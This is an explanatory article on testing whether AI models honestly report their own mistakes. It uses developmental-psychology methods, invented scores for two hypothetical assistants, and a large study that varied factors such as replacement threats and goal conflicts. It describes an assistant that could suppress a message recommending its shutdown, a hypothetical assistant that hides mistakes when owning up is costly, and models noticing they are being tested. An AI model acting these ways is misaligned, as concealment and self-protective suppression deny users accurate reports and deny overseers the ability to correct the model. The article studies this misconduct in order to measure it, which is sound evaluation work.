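Psychologists who study babies and animals can't ask their subjects to explain themselves, so they have had to become good at this kind of comparison. Mitchell drew on their methods in *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models* (*AI Magazine*, 2026). The table pairs each principle with a case from *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* and adds a way to apply the principle in the test of the assistant.

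| Principle | Case | Use in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Be aware of your tendency to see human traits | A monkey's "smile" signals terror | Don't take an apology as proof of honesty |
| Doubt all hypotheses, including your own, and run controls | Clever Hans | Include scenarios with no mistake |
| Vary the test items | Analogies in shuffled alphabets | Change the wording and the documents |
| Be curious about mechanisms | Children who can count before they know what the numbers mean | Find out what prompts the assistant to own up |
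| Separate performance from competence | Babies who don't search for a hidden toy | Check that the assistant can find the mistake |
| Analyse errors and accept negative results | GPT-4 erring more when the right answer is an unlikely string of words | Record whether it missed a mistake or invented one |

The hidden toy experiment shows why the fifth principle matters. Babies under about nine months don't look for a toy that has been hidden, and Jean Piaget concluded that they don't know an object still exists when it is out of sight. Many later researchers think the babies do know, but forget to search or can't yet coordinate the movements.

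Mitchell thinks the second principle is perhaps the most important and that people who evaluate AI largely ignore it. Her main example, apart from Clever Hans, is a dispute about babies that has lasted almost twenty years.

### The puppets on the hill

In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that babies aged six and ten months prefer characters who help others. The babies watched a wooden circle with googly eyes try to climb a hill and fail. In some scenes a helper pushed the climber to the top, and in others a hinderer pushed it back down. When offered both characters, most babies reached for the helper. The babies might have liked upward movement, so the researchers replaced the climber with a block that had no eyes and never moved by itself. Babies then chose the character that pushed the block up about as often as the one that pushed it down.

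Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed another difference between the scenes. The climber bounced when it reached the top but didn't bounce after the hinderer pushed it to the bottom. They staged their own version of the scenes for three groups of 16 babies. When the climber bounced only at the top, 12 babies chose the helper. When it bounced only at the bottom, 12 chose the hinderer, and when it bounced in both places, the babies split evenly. Scarf and colleagues concluded that the babies chose whichever character they associated with the bouncing.

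But the new scenes also differed in other ways. The original climber's pupils were fixed so that it always looked uphill. In the new scenes its pupils were loose and it often looked downhill, so babies may not have realized that it wanted to reach the top. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, showed one group of babies videos of the original scenes and another group videos of the scenes by Scarf and colleagues. With the original scenes, 20 of 24 babies chose the helper, but with the others only 9 of 24 did. Both groups saw the climber bounce at the top, so bouncing can't explain the difference.

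The original finding, however, has not replicated well. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 babies chose the helper. Mitchell reports that a 2024 study with many more babies in 37 laboratories found no significant preference. A narrower claim may still hold, because *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) reports a preference for helpers in a different scene, involving a ball, when researchers measured where babies looked instead of what they reached for.

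In the infant studies, each team controlled for the differences it noticed, and another team then noticed one more. Similarly, a tester who adds a threat to an AI scenario may also make it longer, tenser or more obviously a test, and any of these could change what the model does. Sample size mattered as much as clever design, since it took a study in 37 laboratories to show how weak the evidence was for infants' preference for helpers. Varying the scenario matters too, because results from one scene on a hill can't support a claim about helping in general. AI testers have less excuse for relying on one scenario and a few runs, because they can repeat a test on a model thousands of times, whereas infants get bored or hungry.

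### Building the pairs

To test the assistant, the company writes 40 base scenarios about work such as bookkeeping, programming, translation and booking travel. Each scenario has two versions, one in which the assistant has made a mistake and one in which it has done the same work correctly (for example, the spreadsheet contains all 30 invoices). The assistant passes a pair only if it reports the mistake in the first version and doesn't report one in the second. An assistant that always reports a mistake, or never does, therefore passes none of the pairs.

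The company then writes five variants of each pair, which gives 200 pairs and 400 conversations. The first variant is plain. The second rewords the user's messages, because wording can affect conduct as well as accuracy. For example, the AI Security Institute reported in April 2026 that the phrasing of a user's message affects sycophancy, or how readily models tell people what they want to hear. The third changes names, dates and other details that have no bearing on honesty. UAB points out, in an article about the roadmap by Haas and colleagues, that deceit is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday.

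The fourth variant removes cues that might make the scenario look like a test. Real work tends to involve long files, unfinished emails and other clutter, and seldom presents a neat dilemma. The tester can also record whether the assistant mentions being tested, although silence doesn't prove that it hasn't noticed. In the fifth variant, the user says she will switch to another company's assistant if she finds one more mistake, so owning up could lose the company a customer. None of these changes makes it right to conceal the missing invoice.

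Before running the test, the company has to check that the assistant can find the mistakes. A tester asks it to compare the invoices with the spreadsheet, in separate conversations because the request is also a hint. If the assistant still can't find the omission, its silence in the main test is almost no evidence about its honesty. Testers also often have to write the mistake into the conversation themselves, and a model might recognize that the work isn't its own. Using real mistakes that the assistant has made is safer, when there are enough of them.

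People should get the same items, but their results have a different use here than in a test of understanding. If careful people can't find a mistake or don't agree that it needs reporting, the item is bad. If they find it but keep quiet for fear of losing a customer, that doesn't excuse the assistant, because a company may reasonably want an assistant that is more honest than its staff.

Finally, the company should keep at least one kind of change, such as the costly admission, out of both its training data and anything it publishes, because a pass is weaker evidence once a model has practised that kind of change. Keeping every kind secret would stop outsiders from finding faults in the test, so a sensible compromise is to publish some and replace them once they become familiar.

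### Two assistants with the same score

Here are invented results for two assistants.

| Kind of pair | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 32/40 | 40/40 |
| Reworded | 31/40 | 40/40 |
| New details | 33/40 | 40/40 |
| Fewer signs of a test | 32/40 | 40/40 |
| Costly to own up | 32/40 | 0/40 |
| All pairs | 160/200 | 160/200 |
| Real mistakes not reported | 20 | 40 |
| Mistakes invented | 20 | 0 |

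Both assistants pass 80% of the pairs, and both get 360 of the 400 conversations right. A company that looked only at those figures would have no reason to prefer one assistant over the other.

Assistant A fails about a fifth of the pairs of every kind, and it invents mistakes as often as it misses them. It seems to have trouble telling whether it has made a mistake. If it also does badly when a tester asks it to compare the files, the company can conclude that A is unreliable at checking its work, but has no evidence that A conceals anything. If A finds nearly all the mistakes when asked, the company should look for another explanation, such as that A doesn't check its work unless asked.

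Assistant B reports every mistake in the other variants, but none when the user's threat gives it a reason to hide them. It can evidently find these mistakes, unless the threat distracts it. The company can conclude that it shouldn't rely on B to admit mistakes after a user makes a threat like this. It can't yet conclude that B is protecting itself, because B might have taken the user's irritation as a request to stop reporting problems.

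More changes can help decide between these explanations. In one, the user threatens to switch to another courier instead of another assistant, so the conversation is just as tense but the assistant isn't at risk of being replaced. If B now reports the mistake, the tone alone didn't cause its silence. In another, the user keeps the threat but adds that she wants to hear about anything that is wrong. According to AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, if a clarification stops the misconduct, ambiguity is a reasonable explanation for it. Another possible explanation is that a clear instruction outweighed a motive for silence.

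The company also has to decide how precise the scores are. As with the variants of a word problem, the five variants of a scenario aren't independent. If k is the number of variants per scenario, and ρ measures how alike their results are on a scale from 0 to 1, then n pairs are worth about

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent pairs. With ρ = 0, A's 200 pairs count in full and its score of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. With ρ = 1, they are worth only 40 pairs, and the margin is about 12 points. For B, the first four rows show 160 passes and no failures. If those pairs were independent, the company could be 95% confident that B fails less than 2% of such pairs. With only 40 separate scenarios, a limit of about 7% is safer. Both figures assume that the scenarios resemble the assistant's real work, which no formula can guarantee.

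### What have evaluators learned from doing this?

In *Propensity Inference*, a much larger study for AISI, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 environments in which a model could do something people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. They varied 12 features of these environments independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

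Six of the features were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing its own goals. These included whether the AI's goals conflicted with people's, whether someone was threatening to replace it, and whether the misconduct would achieve anything. The other six included the date, irrelevant filler, and instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour. Since some features had as many as eight settings, there were more than seven million possible combinations. The researchers therefore chose settings at random and estimated the effect of each feature with a regression:

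log(p / (1 − p)) = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here p is the probability of misconduct and cᵢ(Fᵢ) is the effect of the setting chosen for feature i. The starting level b differs for each model in each environment, so the researchers could combine models that misbehave often with models that rarely do. The formula uses odds because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change in a model's conduct than a rise from 50% to 54%, although both are four percentage points.

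Giving a model a goal raised the odds of misconduct by a factor of roughly 1.5, as did making its goals conflict with people's. When either change had a large effect on a particular model in a particular environment, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Instructions mattered about as much. Overall, strategic and non-strategic features explained roughly equal shares of the behaviour. Whether the misconduct could succeed made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that models aren't strongly driven by consequences, though they note that the chance of success was often less prominent in their scenarios than the conflicts and threats.

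Even a large effect can be hard to interpret. In one environment, a user asks the assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models practically never failed to send it unless the assistant's goals conflicted with the user's. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the models had often stopped to ask the user for clarification, which might be reasonable when the conflict is serious. The conflict changed the models' behaviour, but that doesn't establish that they were disobeying the user to pursue a goal.

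The conflict also made the Claude 4.5 models somewhat more likely to say that they were being tested. So a change that the researchers designed to vary one thing also varied another, as with the puppets' eyes. They detected this by running the same regression on mentions of being tested as on misconduct, which other testers could easily do too.

The researchers also had to modify the environments until some misconduct appeared, because the first versions typically produced none. This can create a false result. Suppose a tester tries 20 wordings of a scenario containing a threat, running each 20 times, and the true rate of misconduct is 5% for every wording. There is about a 79% chance that at least one wording will produce misconduct in 15% or more of its runs. If the tester picks that wording, removes the threat and runs it again, the rate will probably fall towards 5%, even if the threat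 never had any effect. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by testing their modifications on randomly chosen settings and models, so that they weren't favouring the threatening versions. They acknowledge that environments built to produce misconduct may still be a poor guide to ordinary use.

The regression adds up the effects of individual features, so it can miss features that are dangerous only in combination, such as a conflict of goals and a lack of supervision. An evaluator who wants to know the worst case should search for such combinations separately, then confirm them with new runs.

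### What would it cost?

If the company runs each of its 400 conversations five times, to separate the effect of a change from random variation, it has 2,000 answers to mark for each assistant. At 10 dollars an answer, human marking would cost 20,000 dollars. Järviniemi and colleagues used language models as judges instead. They gave the judges a specific description of the misconduct in each environment, and revised the instructions until they rarely disagreed with the judges' decisions. Automatic marking makes additional runs cheap, but someone still has to check a sample of the answers, particularly the failures.

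Writing good scenarios is harder to automate. Järviniemi and colleagues say their biggest bottleneck was inventing environments in which all 12 features made sense. New scenarios usually add more information than new variants. With ρ at 0.5, 40 scenarios with five variants each give about as much information as 67 independent pairs, while 100 scenarios with two variants each give as much as about 133, for the same number of conversations. Language models can simulate environments with much less effort, but Järviniemi and colleagues warn that the results may be less structured and lower in quality.

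A company with little money could start with the plain pair and the costly pair for each of the 40 scenarios, and add the other variants only if an assistant does well enough to be worth using. It would have found the difference between A and B from those 80 pairs.

### Is it enough to predict what a model will do?

Someone might object that the company needs to know what its assistant will do, not whether it understands honesty or why it owns up. Chen and colleagues concede that performance may matter most for AI systems used as tools.

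This is right about much of the evidence. Suppose half of B's mistakes at work will be ones that have bad consequences if B admits them. We would predict from the average score that B will pass 80% of such pairs, but from the breakdown by kind that it will pass 50%. The second prediction is much better, and it involves no claim about what B understands.

Counting is less useful in situations the company hasn't tested. Suppose the user threatens to switch assistants, but an auditor will find the missing invoice tomorrow. If B was keeping quiet to avoid blame, it now has a reason to speak up, because the user will find out anyway, but if it took the threat as a request for silence, it should still keep quiet. Both explanations fit all 400 conversations equally well, so the company can't use the scores to predict what B will do, however it rearranges them. Knowing the reason for an effect helps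 to predict behaviour in new cases, and AISI makes this same argument for developing models of how AI systems make decisions.

*Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs* proposes judging such explanations by how well they predict behaviour in environments the researchers have held back. The company could write down what each explanation implies for ten new kinds of scenario, then run those scenarios. This gives the objector most of what they want, because the company can ignore any explanation in terms of understanding, beliefs or goals that doesn't improve the predictions.

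Claims about understanding can also help the company decide what to fix. A tool that compares the spreadsheet with the invoices would probably help assistant A, which seems unable to tell when it has made a mistake. It wouldn't help assistant B, which already finds the mistakes but doesn't report them.
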